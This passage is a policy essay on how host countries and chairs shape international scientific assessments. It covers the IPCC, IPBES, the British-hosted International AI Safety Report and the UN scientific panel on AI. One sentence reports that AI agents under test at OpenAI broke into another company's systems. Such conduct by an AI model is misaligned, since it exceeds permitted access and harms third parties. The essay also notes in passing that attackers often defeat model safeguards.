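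But Britain was already developing climate models before it became a host. The Met Office had been building a global model since the 1960s and used one to study the effects of carbon dioxide in the early 1980s. Thatcher gave a speech on global warming in September 1988, and on 7 November, before Houghton took the chair, a committee of British scientists responded by recommending investment in modelling. The committee wanted Britain to be able to check American predictions for itself, a motive unrelated to running a support unit.

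The field was also moving toward global models in other countries. American centres had done most of the carbon-doubling experiments by 1988, and Germany was paying for a large climate computing centre in Hamburg. A laboratory in Princeton completed the first successful transient run, shortly before the Hadley Centre did. The regional technique came from a research centre in Colorado, where scientists had studied the future climate of possible nuclear waste sites. If the United States had hosted Working Group I, the group's report would almost certainly have relied on global models too.

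There is much better evidence that the assessment influenced its host. Hosting part of it changed British science by giving Houghton an argument for money and officials a date to aim for. This may then have affected later assessments indirectly, because the Hadley Centre's results became part of the research that the IPCC reviews. The AI Security Institute's experiments could affect the AI Safety Report in the same way, though the effect would be smaller if others were about to publish the same thing, as Princeton was.

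Hosting could still have made a smaller difference. A host with a strong tradition in the study of past climates might have given that subject more space in the reports, or pushed less hard for regional forecasts. The British archives and later interviews with officials and scientists can't settle this, because they concern the founding of a research centre, not the text of the reports. A direct test would compare how many pages Working Group I gave to models, observations and past climates under Britain and under later hosts, adjusting for how much research existed on each subject at the time.

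### The United States stops paying

Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, was the American co-chair of Working Group III for the seventh assessment. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2024) set out a plan for a support unit with several sites, with its head and its head of science in Washington. A second group worked in Asheville, North Carolina, and a third began in Kuala Lumpur, near the Malaysian co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira. Nine of the ten staff were American personnel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*.

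The Trump administration ended this arrangement in February 2025. From 14 February it barred the unit's American staff from working for the IPCC, according to press reports that Keating and colleagues cite, and NASA terminated the contract. A NASA spokesperson attributed the decision to guidance on cutting non-essential consulting contracts. The administration also kept Calvin and the US delegation away from the Hangzhou meeting, which opened on 24 February. The United States had never before missed an IPCC session. Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* warned at the time that losing the unit would ensure delays in the working group.

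The administration then dismissed Calvin from NASA, as Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC* reported. She kept her IPCC post because governments had elected her to it and NASA couldn't remove her. In August of that year, Skea said, "We see no route to her leaving that role", according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. In March 2026, Calvin presented the working group's progress to governments in Bangkok.

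Other countries gradually replaced the lost staff. A new head of science started in Germany in May 2025, and a senior scientist joined in Kuala Lumpur in October. Staff at a university in Singapore took on some of the computer support. In March 2026 the co-chairs were still recruiting two people in Luxembourg, and by then they were thanking nine governments, including that of the United States, for supporting the unit during the cycle.

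All the chapter teams delivered their first drafts on time despite predictions of a delay, and an internal review began on 23 February 2026. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that all three working groups had moved on to the next draft by the middle of the year. Working Group III had to meet online, but this was because of travel restrictions in the Middle East.

Governments still disagree about when to publish the assessment, a dispute that began before the American departure. Many developed countries and small island states want the reports in time for a UN review of climate progress in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia and others want more time for developing countries to contribute and review drafts. China also favoured a later date and hosted the Hangzhou meeting, but the meeting ended without a decision. Hosting a meeting for a week evidently gives a government less control than employing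 the staff year-round.

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. The Federal Register published his memorandum as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains that the IPCC has no formal exit procedure. A government leaves when it stops attending meetings, nominating authors and paying, and the United States had already stopped doing all three.

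The loss of money may matter more than the loss of the unit. The United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor. It gave nothing in 2025. The IPCC's secretariat warned in March 2026 that its cash would run out by the end of 2028 on current trends, but Skea said the current budget should cover the planned reports through 2029 except in the worst cases, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The panel spends about $9 million a year, which a few rich countries could easily cover. South Korea promised to double its contribution, and Sweden promised to raise its contribution by 150 per cent. Other donors also stepped in when the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017.

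The US government nominated no scientists for the assessment, but American scientists could still join through other channels, and 55 authors across the three reports have American affiliations. Universities and charities are paying for travel that the government would once have covered. The US government will have no say in the wording of the summaries unless it returns. It has given up the influence that every member has, as well as any extra influence it had as a host.

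### Almost a natural experiment

The AI reports lack a case in which the host changed and everything else stayed the same. Working Group III is the closest to one so far. Its co-chairs did not change, and experts had drafted the outline before the Trump administration barred the American staff from IPCC work, but most of the other work was still to come. If the host's staff influence an assessment mainly through the choice of authors and the handling of drafts, replacing them should have a visible effect on the chapters.

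Working Group III chose its authors after the contract ended, and they differ somewhat from those of the previous assessment.

| | Sixth assessment, selected | Seventh assessment, nominated | Seventh assessment, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors | 226 | 1,211 | 222 |
| From developing countries or economies in transition | 109 (48%) | 590 (49%) | 113 (51%) |
| Women | 69 (31%) | 452 (37%) | 92 (41%) |
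| New to the IPCC | 102 (45%) | 682 (56%) | 133 (60%) |

There is little reason to credit the new support staff with these changes. The people selected resembled the people nominated, and the bureau had held webinars for many regions to widen the pool. The share from developing countries barely changed, though that is where one might expect the loss of an American office to have an effect.

The finished report will be harder to interpret than the list of authors because the host changed at the same time as American policy, and because the most powerful member will be absent when governments approve the summary. Under Stone's theory of informal control, we would expect that absence to matter more than the location of the staff. Readers could partly distinguish the two effects by examining the chapters and the summary separately. A change of emphasis that appears only in the summary probably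 comes from the governments approving it, while one that runs through the chapters could come from the new staff, the authors or newer research. There will also be no American-supported version for comparison.

The episode shows that a host can damage an assessment within days by leaving. But threatening to leave gives the host little leverage if other countries can supply replacements, as they could here for a unit of ten people. Britain would have more leverage over the AI Safety Report because the report's whole secretariat depends on two institutions, and it has no elected bureau or other support units to keep it going.

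### The biodiversity platform

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for nature roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Germany hosts its secretariat in Bonn, and technical support units in several other countries help with particular assessments and tasks.

IPBES divides its subject more finely than the IPCC does. Its current work includes separate assessments of biodiversity monitoring and spatial planning, as well as a second global assessment. A country that supports the unit for one of these can't take space from another topic, because the member states have already fixed the subject and take part in scoping. It could still influence how the report frames that subject, for instance by suggesting authors who treat a forest mainly as an economic asset. Countries also have a reason to offer staff for subjects they already care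 about, so, as with secondments, a report that reflected its supporter's interests would be weak evidence that the supporter had changed it.

The secretariat in Bonn, by contrast, deals with every assessment, so if any host could affect the balance between topics, it would be Germany. But the governments that decide the programme can easily see that balance, while choices within a single report are harder to monitor.

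Trump's January 2026 memorandum also ordered the United States to leave IPBES. Governments met in Manchester the following month for the platform's twelfth session, and work on all three assessments continued.

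## The International AI Safety Report under a British secretariat

Each government behind the International AI Safety Report has one seat on an advisory panel, and the British staff who serve the chair also run the panel. The governments do not elect the report's leaders, as they do at the IPCC, or decide its programme, as they do at IPBES. The public evidence on whether Britain has shaped the agenda comes mostly from the rules, the lists of contributors and the contents pages of three editions: the interim report of May 2024, the first full report of January 2025 and the second of February 2026.

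### Rules written for the first report

The UK government announced the rules in February 2024 and said they were inspired by practice in bodies such as the IPCC. Under the rules, the chair makes the final decisions, while the secretariat handles administration and, in the words of the UK government text, advises the chair "in all their duties". The secretariat also recruits writers, works with the participating governments to form the advisory panel, convenes the panel and collates its comments.

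A panel member's written objection therefore reaches the chair through British officials, who have already sorted it with everyone else's. The rules don't require them to pass on the original comments. But the chair presides over the panel's meetings, at least two for each report, and can hear objections there directly. If members disagree, he and the secretariat look for a consensus. If they can't find one, he decides, and a member who still objects to the near-final draft may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

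The interim report used this provision and has a section headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such section. Members may have had fewer objections or settled for footnotes.

The rules also provide for an open process, except where openness would raise "government confidentiality and security classification issues". Any government can use this exception, but the host probably has the most reason to, since its institute tests AI models before companies release them.

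Most of these provisions applied only to the first report. One paragraph limits all the rules on organization and procedure to the report's "first two iterations", meaning the interim report and the full report of January 2025. Another calls for the rules to be reviewed and updated before any further report. The rules' web page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), has a change log that, as of October 2025, listed only one change, to the list of panel members. Unless Britain agreed new rules without publishing them there, it prepared the 2026 edition under procedures that had formally lapsed.

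Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead briefly describe how they worked. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read a consolidated one. The panel's role seems to have shrunk. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel's members for "initially shaping the report's scope". In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only". That sentence may be there mainly so that governments don't seem to endorse the text. If it is literally true, governments lost their collective say over scope in the same edition that changed the scope, while the secretariat kept its role alongside the chair.

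### Crown ownership, forewords and staff

Each edition carries a number in the research series of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry that contains the AI Security Institute. The interim report was DSIT 2024/009, and an update the UK government issued in October 2025 was DSIT 2025/033. AI Governance Tracker's *DSIT publishes International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.)* lists the latest edition as DSIT 2026/001. The 2024 rules gave the Crown ownership of only the first report, but the Crown also owns the 2026 edition. Crown ownership gives Britain little control in practice, because the licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text.

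A British minister has written or co-signed a foreword to every edition, alongside a minister from the country hosting the next summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. The titles of the British contributions follow the government's changing vocabulary, from "AI Safety is a shared global issue" in 2024 to "Building a secure future for AI through international cooperation" in 2026. The 2026 text also praised the AI Security Institute by name. Britain's new vocabulary is easiest to find in these contributions, since the report itself kept the word "safety" in its title after the institute had dropped it.

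Publicity for the report has moved away from the ministry. DSIT's press office handled the launch in January 2025. Its release, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, quoted the technology secretary on how AI served the government's "Plan for Change", a domestic political programme. A month later, Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) called the work a "U.K. government report". For the 2026 edition, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report issued a release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The report also now has its own website, and the UK government has withdrawn its page for the 2025 edition.

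The staff has changed in the same direction. In January 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed eight people from the British institute and two from Mila, the chair's institute. That November, the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) listed eight and five. Mila's share of the named staff rose from a fifth to more than a third in less than a year, and it stayed there in the 2026 edition. Both of the Mila staff from January 2025 were still listed in 2026, but only three of the eight British staff were. If experience gives staff influence, the chair's side has become more influential.

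However, Britain's seat on the panel has moved to the host ministry, DSIT. The government's chief scientific adviser, who serves every department, held it for the interim report, and DSIT's chief scientific adviser has held it since. DSIT now employs most of the secretariat, publishes the report and supplies the British member of the panel that advises on it.

### More writers based in Britain

The 2024 rules give the secretariat its clearest advisory role in choosing authors, so the count below groups them by country. It includes writers of every rank, such as lead writers and chapter leads, but not the chair, the scientific lead or the advisers. Each writer is assigned to the country where their first listed institution has its main office, whatever their nationality. Independent writers, and one whose organization is hard to place, are not assigned a country.

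| Edition | Writers | Britain | United States | Elsewhere | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 16 | 1 (6%) | 10 (63%) | 5 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 29 | 5 (17%) | 16 (55%) | 7 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 33 | 11 (33%) | 11 (33%) | 8 | 3 |

The British share has risen fivefold in under two years. This result depends slightly on how one classifies small research groups with international staff. Without the three writers from Forethought and Apollo Research, the British total for 2026 falls to eight, or 24 per cent, which is still more than in 2025.

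To interpret these percentages, we need to know what share of suitably qualified people work in Britain, and nobody has published that figure. If it were 20 per cent, picking 33 names at random would produce 6.6 writers from Britain on average (33 × 0.2), and 11 or more about one time in twenty. If it were 30 per cent, 11 or more would come up about four times in ten and would need no explanation. A share of 30 per cent isn't absurd, because Oxford, Cambridge and London have an unusual concentration of researchers who study frontier AI risks.

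The baseline may also have changed. When the 2026 edition dropped copyright and the environment but kept loss of control, the pool of suitable authors shifted towards research groups that specialize in advanced AI, many of which are British. The narrower scope could therefore have led to the selection of British authors, or the secretariat could have used its contacts to recruit authors who preferred a narrower scope. The author lists are consistent with both explanations. The secretariat's files might show which is right if they record who suggested each author and when.

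Other appointments are evidence against a general British tilt. The chair also appoints the senior advisers, and the British share of these has hardly changed, going from 5 of 26 to 5 of 32 to 4 of 24. Only one of the nine people most responsible for the 2026 text (two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers) works at a British institution. None of the 33 writers lists the AI Security Institute as an affiliation.

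The British share of outside reviewers has fallen. The interim report acknowledged comments from five organizations, all "UK-based", including the host institute. In January 2025, five of the 19 civil society reviewers were British, and in 2026 the same five were among 30. The secretariat was working quickly in early 2024 and seems to have asked the people it knew, then looked further when it had time. The early reliance on British reviewers had an innocent cause and faded within a year, but it is probably the clearest sign of the host's influence in the documents.

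### What the three editions cover

The contents pages show which risks have their own section. The page counts below run from the start of one section to the start of the next, so they may be off by a page.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025, pages | February 2026, pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content, scams and other crime | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation of opinion | Yes | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | 7 | 7 |
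| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | Yes | 8 | None |
| Loss of control | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Labour markets | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | No | None | 7 |
| Global divide in AI | Yes | 4 | None |
| Market concentration | Yes | 5 | None |
| Environment | Yes | 11 | None |
| Privacy | Yes | 5 | None |
| Copyright | Yes | 5 | None |
| **Total** | **13 sections** | **87** | **51** |

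The 2026 edition dropped six sections and added one. A footnote lists four of the six as examples of what the edition no longer addresses. It does not mention the other two, on the global divide and market concentration, which are the topics that matter most to countries without large AI companies. Some of the material on these two topics may survive elsewhere in the edition, which reports that adoption is very uneven between regions. The Indian minister's foreword also lists "concentration of power" among the challenges the edition reviews.

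The six omitted sections had taken up 38 of the 87 pages on risks in the 2025 edition, and the environment had the longest section of all. That edition had the same host country and the same chair.

Malicious use, which covers the first four rows of the table, filled 26 pages in both editions, but its share of these pages rose from 30 to 51 per cent. Nearly all of that rise came from the decision to drop six sections. Without them, malicious use would already have filled 26 of the 2025 edition's remaining 49 pages, or 53 per cent, so the surviving topics did not shift towards security. Any British influence on the change is therefore more likely to lie in the decision about scope, probably made in 2025, than in the drafting that followed.

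### Britain's turn to security

In February 2025, weeks after the first full report came out, Britain renamed its institute and shifted its focus from bias to crime and national security. That month it also declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* described the government as "tight-lipped" about its reasons.

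The chair's team planned the 2026 edition from that February to July. In October, the first of two updates to the 2025 report showed signs of a narrower focus, covering biological risks, cyberattacks and the difficulty of overseeing advanced models.

Two changes to the report would be expected if the institute's new priorities had set its scope. Bias disappeared, as it had from the institute's remit. And a section that both earlier editions had called "harm to individuals through fake content" became "AI-generated content and criminal activity". Its subject is much the same, but the new title emphasizes crime over personal harm. Of all the changes between editions, this reframing matches British policy most closely. However, the section covers scams, fraud and blackmail, which are naturally described as "criminal activity", and a single heading is weak evidence.

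Much else in the report doesn't fit the host's reported shift towards security. Labour markets kept a section, and human autonomy gained one, which covers reliance on AI tools, weaker critical thinking and loneliness among users of AI companions. The section on biological and chemical weapons, a core security topic, is two pages shorter than before, though differences in page design make such small changes unreliable. The shift also doesn't explain why the report dropped the environment, copyright, privacy, market concentration and the global divide, though at most it may have left the host with little reason to defend them.

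Labour markets are a clearer counterexample than human autonomy. The AI Security Institute's persuasion experiments show that its interests are wider than the word "security" suggests, and they may help explain why the section on manipulation grew from five pages to seven.

### The reasons given, and the chair's own

Bengio and colleagues attribute the narrower scope to the consultation, the wish to complement the UN panel, and their view that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest.

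The argument from uncertainty explains only part of the list. The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence for some of the risks it kept, such as harms from AI-generated media, as now robust. It defines emerging risks as those "at the frontier of AI capabilities", but it includes AI companions, which don't need the most advanced models, and leaves out the effects of the most advanced models on privacy. The definition would have allowed a different list, so somebody had to judge which risks counted.

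The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which they also cite, can't explain the change in 2025. It singles out risks at the frontier of AI, but it also mentions fairness and privacy, and the two earlier editions covered those topics under the same declaration.

The consultation is hard to assess because the foreword doesn't name the people consulted or report what they wanted. If many governments asked for a narrower report, the host played only a small part in narrowing it. Under the 2024 rules, the panel's comments went through the secretariat, so British staff probably collected at least some of the answers. The chair's office could clear up much of the doubt by publishing a summary of those answers.

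The wish to complement the UN panel is the most convincing of these reasons, since that panel's preliminary report includes the environment and human rights, as Xinhua noted. The timing is a slight problem for this explanation, because the planning phase ended in July 2025 and the General Assembly settled the panel's terms only in late August. But governments had agreed in principle to create the panel in 2024, and Bengio's team could easily have followed the negotiations.

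The chair's own views could also explain the report's emphasis on loss of control. He called uncontrolled AI agents an "unprecedented threat" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026). The UN panel he co-chairs has no national host, and it also made loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That would suggest the emphasis comes from the chair rather than the secretariat. But the brief responded to an incident that summer, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and any chair might have chosen the topic.

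Bengio tries to keep his roles as researcher and chair of the report separate. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he gave his opinion on treaties as a researcher, not as chair. The page counts in the reports' tables of contents give some support to this separation. Among the topics kept when the scope narrowed, loss of control had 10 of 49 pages (20 per cent) in 2025 and 8 of 51 (16 per cent) in 2026. If Bengio had used the narrower scope to promote his greatest worry, he would presumably have given it more space.

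Bengio chaired all three editions and Britain hosted all three, so neither his long-standing views nor the British secretariat by itself can explain a change that came only with the third. Other things did change in 2025, including British policy, the American government, the plans for a UN panel and the people around the chair. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center and Sören Mindermann of Mila, who had led the writing of the earlier editions, advised Bengio during the planning phase. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl then became lead writers. None of the four lists a British affiliation. If those closest to the chair drew up the new scope, Britain would have had to influence it through the secretariat's advice or an unrecorded conversation.

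### The United States leaves the list

The United States, as the strongest state in AI, may have mattered more than the host. An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the advisory panel for the interim report and for the January 2025 report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025 still included an American, by then a deputy general counsel from the same department. The November 2025 update listed 30 countries on the panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), published in February, listed 29, without the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. They haven't said whether they objected to the content or were leaving another international project.

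The United States thus still had a seat while Bengio's team planned the new scope. Its government was withdrawing from climate work throughout 2025, so it is unlikely to have minded losing the 11 pages on the environment. A chair or secretariat hoping to keep the Americans involved might have dropped such topics without being asked. Clark and Dolan suspect this kind of anticipation at the World Bank, but here it would have favored the most powerful member rather than the host. This is a guess, and if the narrower scope was a concession to Washington, it did not keep the United States involved.

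The withdrawal left the American government without a nominee, but the 11 writers at American institutions stayed, as did reviewers from the large American companies. The list of industry reviewers included OpenAI in 2026, but not in 2025.

### What Britain wants from hosting

Britain has an interest in how the report describes AI companies because its institute needs early access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to demand this access and relies on the companies' goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and warn that its access has come under threat. An official who manages the report's drafts therefore works for an organization that needs to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Google.

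Four of the dropped topics are ones that AI companies would probably prefer the reports not to cover: copyright, privacy, market concentration and the environment. Their omission could be read as the host's influence, but a secretariat intent on pleasing the companies would first have cut other passages that the same publications contain. The November 2025 update reported that skilled attackers who get ten attempts still defeat models' safeguards about half the time, and it included a chart naming the models. The 2026 edition notes that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, and that companies have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

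Britain may also come to want a particular emphasis in the report. In December 2026, Krasodomski urged it to use its G20 presidency to lead on safeguards against loss of control (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). A government that took this advice would find a scientific report on the subject very useful. The institute has also moved closer to policy. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the national AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These developments came too late to affect the 2026 edition, but they give Britain a stronger motive to influence the emphasis of the next one, if it is still the host.

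### No permanent home yet

Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat was to explore options for reports after that year and aim to announce a plan before the first full report appeared. In January 2025 Britain announced only a commitment to host the report until governments agreed on a long-term home. Talks in several forums, including the UN process on digital cooperation and the network of national AI safety institutes, were to inform that choice.

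Neither forum has provided a new home for the report. The UN process led to a separate scientific panel with its own reports. The network has changed both its name and its purpose. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in July 2026 it finished its first guidance on how to test AI systems, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its ten members do not include China or India, which both nominate experts to the report's advisory panel, so it would be a narrower home than the present one.

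By early December 2026 there was no public announcement of a new home for the secretariat, a third edition of the report or who would host that edition. The British commitment still stands and has no end date. The secretariat stays British by default, because governments that want another host must first agree on which one. The 2024 rules also left the search for future arrangements to the secretariat, so British officials have had the task of looking for their own replacement. There is no evidence that they have delayed the search, but they have no strong reason to hurry.

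The chair's position is just as unsettled. In January 2025 the government said only that Bengio would continue "for 2025". He then led the 2026 edition and now also co-chairs the UN panel. The 2024 rules set out what the chair may decide but not how the chair is chosen. Britain picked Bengio. If he steps down while the secretariat is still in London, the choice of his successor could give Britain more influence over the agenda than anything its staff have done to the drafts.

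## The UN scientific panel on AI, which has no national host

Since March 2026, Bengio has also co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, which no single country houses or staffs. The panel's first report can therefore be roughly compared with the AI Safety Report. If they cover different topics, Bengio's own views are unlikely to be the main reason, because he helped to lead both. The AI Safety Report's British secretariat could explain the difference, but so could the UN panel's mandate, its members or its other co-chair, Maria Ressa.

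The UN General Assembly created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss policy. The panel supplies evidence to that forum but makes no recommendations. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, serve for three years and have each promised not to accept instructions from any government. They elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, as the Global Solutions Initiative explains in *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*.

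Some members nevertheless work closely with their own governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Yutaka Matsuo as chair of a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office and Andrei Neznamov as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Neither needs instructions to know what his government wants, so a panel without a national host can still be subject to national influence through its members.

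### The office that governments had tried to avoid

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies provide the panel's secretariat. They preferred to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI, and to limit those bodies to administration and logistics. According to Oweke, these bodies compete for shrinking donations, fight over mandates, lobby governments and interpret the rules to suit themselves. Critics of a national host have much the same worry, that the people managing the drafts will work for an organization with something to gain from the text.

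Governments also disagreed about their own role in the panel. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for guiding it and more say in nominating its experts, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Countries that rarely get their people into a secretariat may see a formal role for every government as protection.

The digital office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, and Oweke doesn't explain how that happened. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 secretariat staff, including Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the office.

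| Work | Employer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | 9 |
| Rapporteurs | UNESCO (3), the telecommunications agency ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the industrial development agency UNIDO (1), the Department of Peace Operations (1) | 9 |
| Editing and drafting | UN University | 3 |

Some of the report's subjects match those of the agencies that employ its rapporteurs. UNESCO, for instance, works on education and culture, and the report covers both. But the panel would need staff who know its subjects no matter who chose them, so the match is weak evidence that the agencies chose the subjects.

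The three drafters, who work most directly on the text, answer to the panel on content and language and to the UN University on administrative matters. They also have to meet the secretariat's deadlines and share their work with it. The panel describes this arrangement as a way to protect its scientific independence. The arrangement should make it harder for the digital office to order a change of wording, but a UN body still manages the drafters' contracts. A drafter who hopes for another UN job has some reason to please the UN as a whole.

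On the AI Safety Report, Bengio gets comparable help from Mila, the institute he founded, but Britain has paid for at least some of it. Kahl reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the British government gave notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract for Mila, awarded without competition. Mila could then employ researchers and writers who answered to Bengio as chair. The growth in Mila staff, which looked like a counterweight to the British office, seems to have depended partly on British money.

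The UN panel's procedures are also less settled than those of the climate and biodiversity bodies, where all member governments decide the rules. According to Oweke, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write its rules. The members mostly meet online, and few of them know how the UN works. The United Nations states that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that no UN body reviews or approves the findings. Even so, experienced staff are likely to have more influence while the rules are unwritten, because members will ask them how things are normally done.

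### Three governments and a private fund

The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind. It gives no amounts.

Without a host to cover its costs, the panel has to ask for money in public. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records Bengio telling the General Assembly on 19 June that more in-person meetings were vital and asking governments to fund them. A chair with one committed host would not need to ask publicly. But a panel with several donors can carry on if one withdraws.

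Of the donors, Spain comes closest to being a host. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the panel's founding resolution. In April 2026 the panel met for three days in Madrid, where members discussed the structure and scope of their report. The donor list doesn't show whether Spain paid for the meeting. The report contains no obviously Spanish priority, and only one of the panel's 40 members is Spanish. Providing a venue for a few days probably gives a country little influence over the agenda, as with China and the climate panel's meeting in Hangzhou. The AI panel's November meeting was in Barbados, which was not among the donors listed in July.

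### How the members picked seven topics

Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel as a whole chose seven themes, looking for those most relevant to policy, and formed a working group for each:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic effects
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
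6. Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and joined the one where they thought they could contribute most. Anyone could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. After Madrid, an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group made the urgent decisions about the text.

A secretariat that wanted to remove a theme would have had to persuade many people, any of whom could have raised the matter at the full panel's weekly meeting. Influencing the details would have been easier. The panel met online more than 60 times in about three months, and Ressa told journalists that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to UN Transcripts' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Busy scientists working at that speed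 would probably accept a lot of wording from the staff.

The search for consensus also shaped the report. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree will move towards the centre. Before publication, each member could refuse to sign off and have the disagreement printed at the end, but nobody did. Under this rule, no single member could block the report, so a host would have gained little by winning over one or two members.

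At the June briefing, India asked the co-chairs to give AI's benefits for developing countries as much attention as its risks. Morocco asked what AI does for development, and Nepal called for attention to AI's environmental footprint. Britain, which still houses the secretariat of the rival AI Safety Report, asked how the panel would avoid duplicating that report. The panel's preliminary report came out 12 days later and covers most of these subjects. The speeches probably didn't put them there, since the panel had already settled its structure, but many governments had made their wishes clear long before, during the founding negotiations.

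### Two reports under one chair

The 2026 AI Safety Report came out in February and the UN panel's preliminary report in July. The table counts each writer under the country where their employer has its main office, as in the earlier count of the AI Safety Report's writers.

| | AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | AI Security Institute and Mila | UN digital office and other UN bodies |
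| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who chooses the writers | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Writers | 33 | 40 |
| Working for British institutions | 11 (33%) | 3 (8%) |
| Working for American institutions | 11 (33%) | 10 (25%) |
| Final decision on the text | The chair | The panel, by broad consensus |

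The UN limits the panel to two members per nationality but doesn't restrict where they work, so the panel has two Americans but ten members at American institutions. Britain's much smaller share may reflect the UN's attention to geographical balance as much as the absence of a British secretariat.

The UN report covers most of what the AI Safety Report had dropped. It has sections on the concentration of AI development, the divide between countries, and human rights, including privacy and discrimination. One of its seven domains includes the environment, but copyright has no section of its own. The report also describes benefits, such as AI screening of more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. Its main subject is general-purpose AI, but it also discusses systems built for a single task.

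The mandate explains most of this. The General Assembly asked the panel to cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks, so the panel would have had to cover health and farming even with a British secretariat. The AI Safety Report had narrowed its scope partly to leave broader concerns to the UN. The mandate can also reduce coverage of a topic. The panel treats the malicious use of biological and chemical technology as outside its remit to the extent that it concerns the military, whereas the AI Safety Report has a full section on biological and chemical weapons.

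Some of the UN report's framing probably comes from Ressa, who has spent years studying disinformation. The AI Safety Report discusses AI-written propaganda as part of the manipulation of opinion, while the UN report has a section called "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". Ressa often uses the phrase "shared reality" in speeches, and at the July press briefing she said she had been saying it for a decade. Nothing in the two reports is as good evidence of a host's influence as this is of a co-chair's.

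Loss of control, Bengio's greatest worry, is less prominent in the UN report than in the AI Safety Report, where it fills 8 of the 51 pages on risks. The UN report has no separate section on it, though it comes first among nine points in the section on AI agents and appears in several other places. Bengio chose the writers of the AI Safety Report, but had to reach agreement with 39 colleagues on the UN report. The difference suggests that a chair's priorities matter more when the chair also appoints the authors. If so, Britain's choice of Bengio in 2023 affected the AI Safety Report more than the same choice would have under the UN's rules.

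Bengio's ties to the British government also complicate a comparison of the two reports. Kahl notes that Bengio joined the advisory board of a British government research programme in July 2025. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, then received a grant of up to £697,756 from the same programme. The government says that the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund, and Kahl presents the matter as a question for institutions, not an accusation. But if British money did affect Bengio's judgement, it would also affect his work for the UN, and comparing the two reports would not reveal it.

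### Traces of the UN in the text

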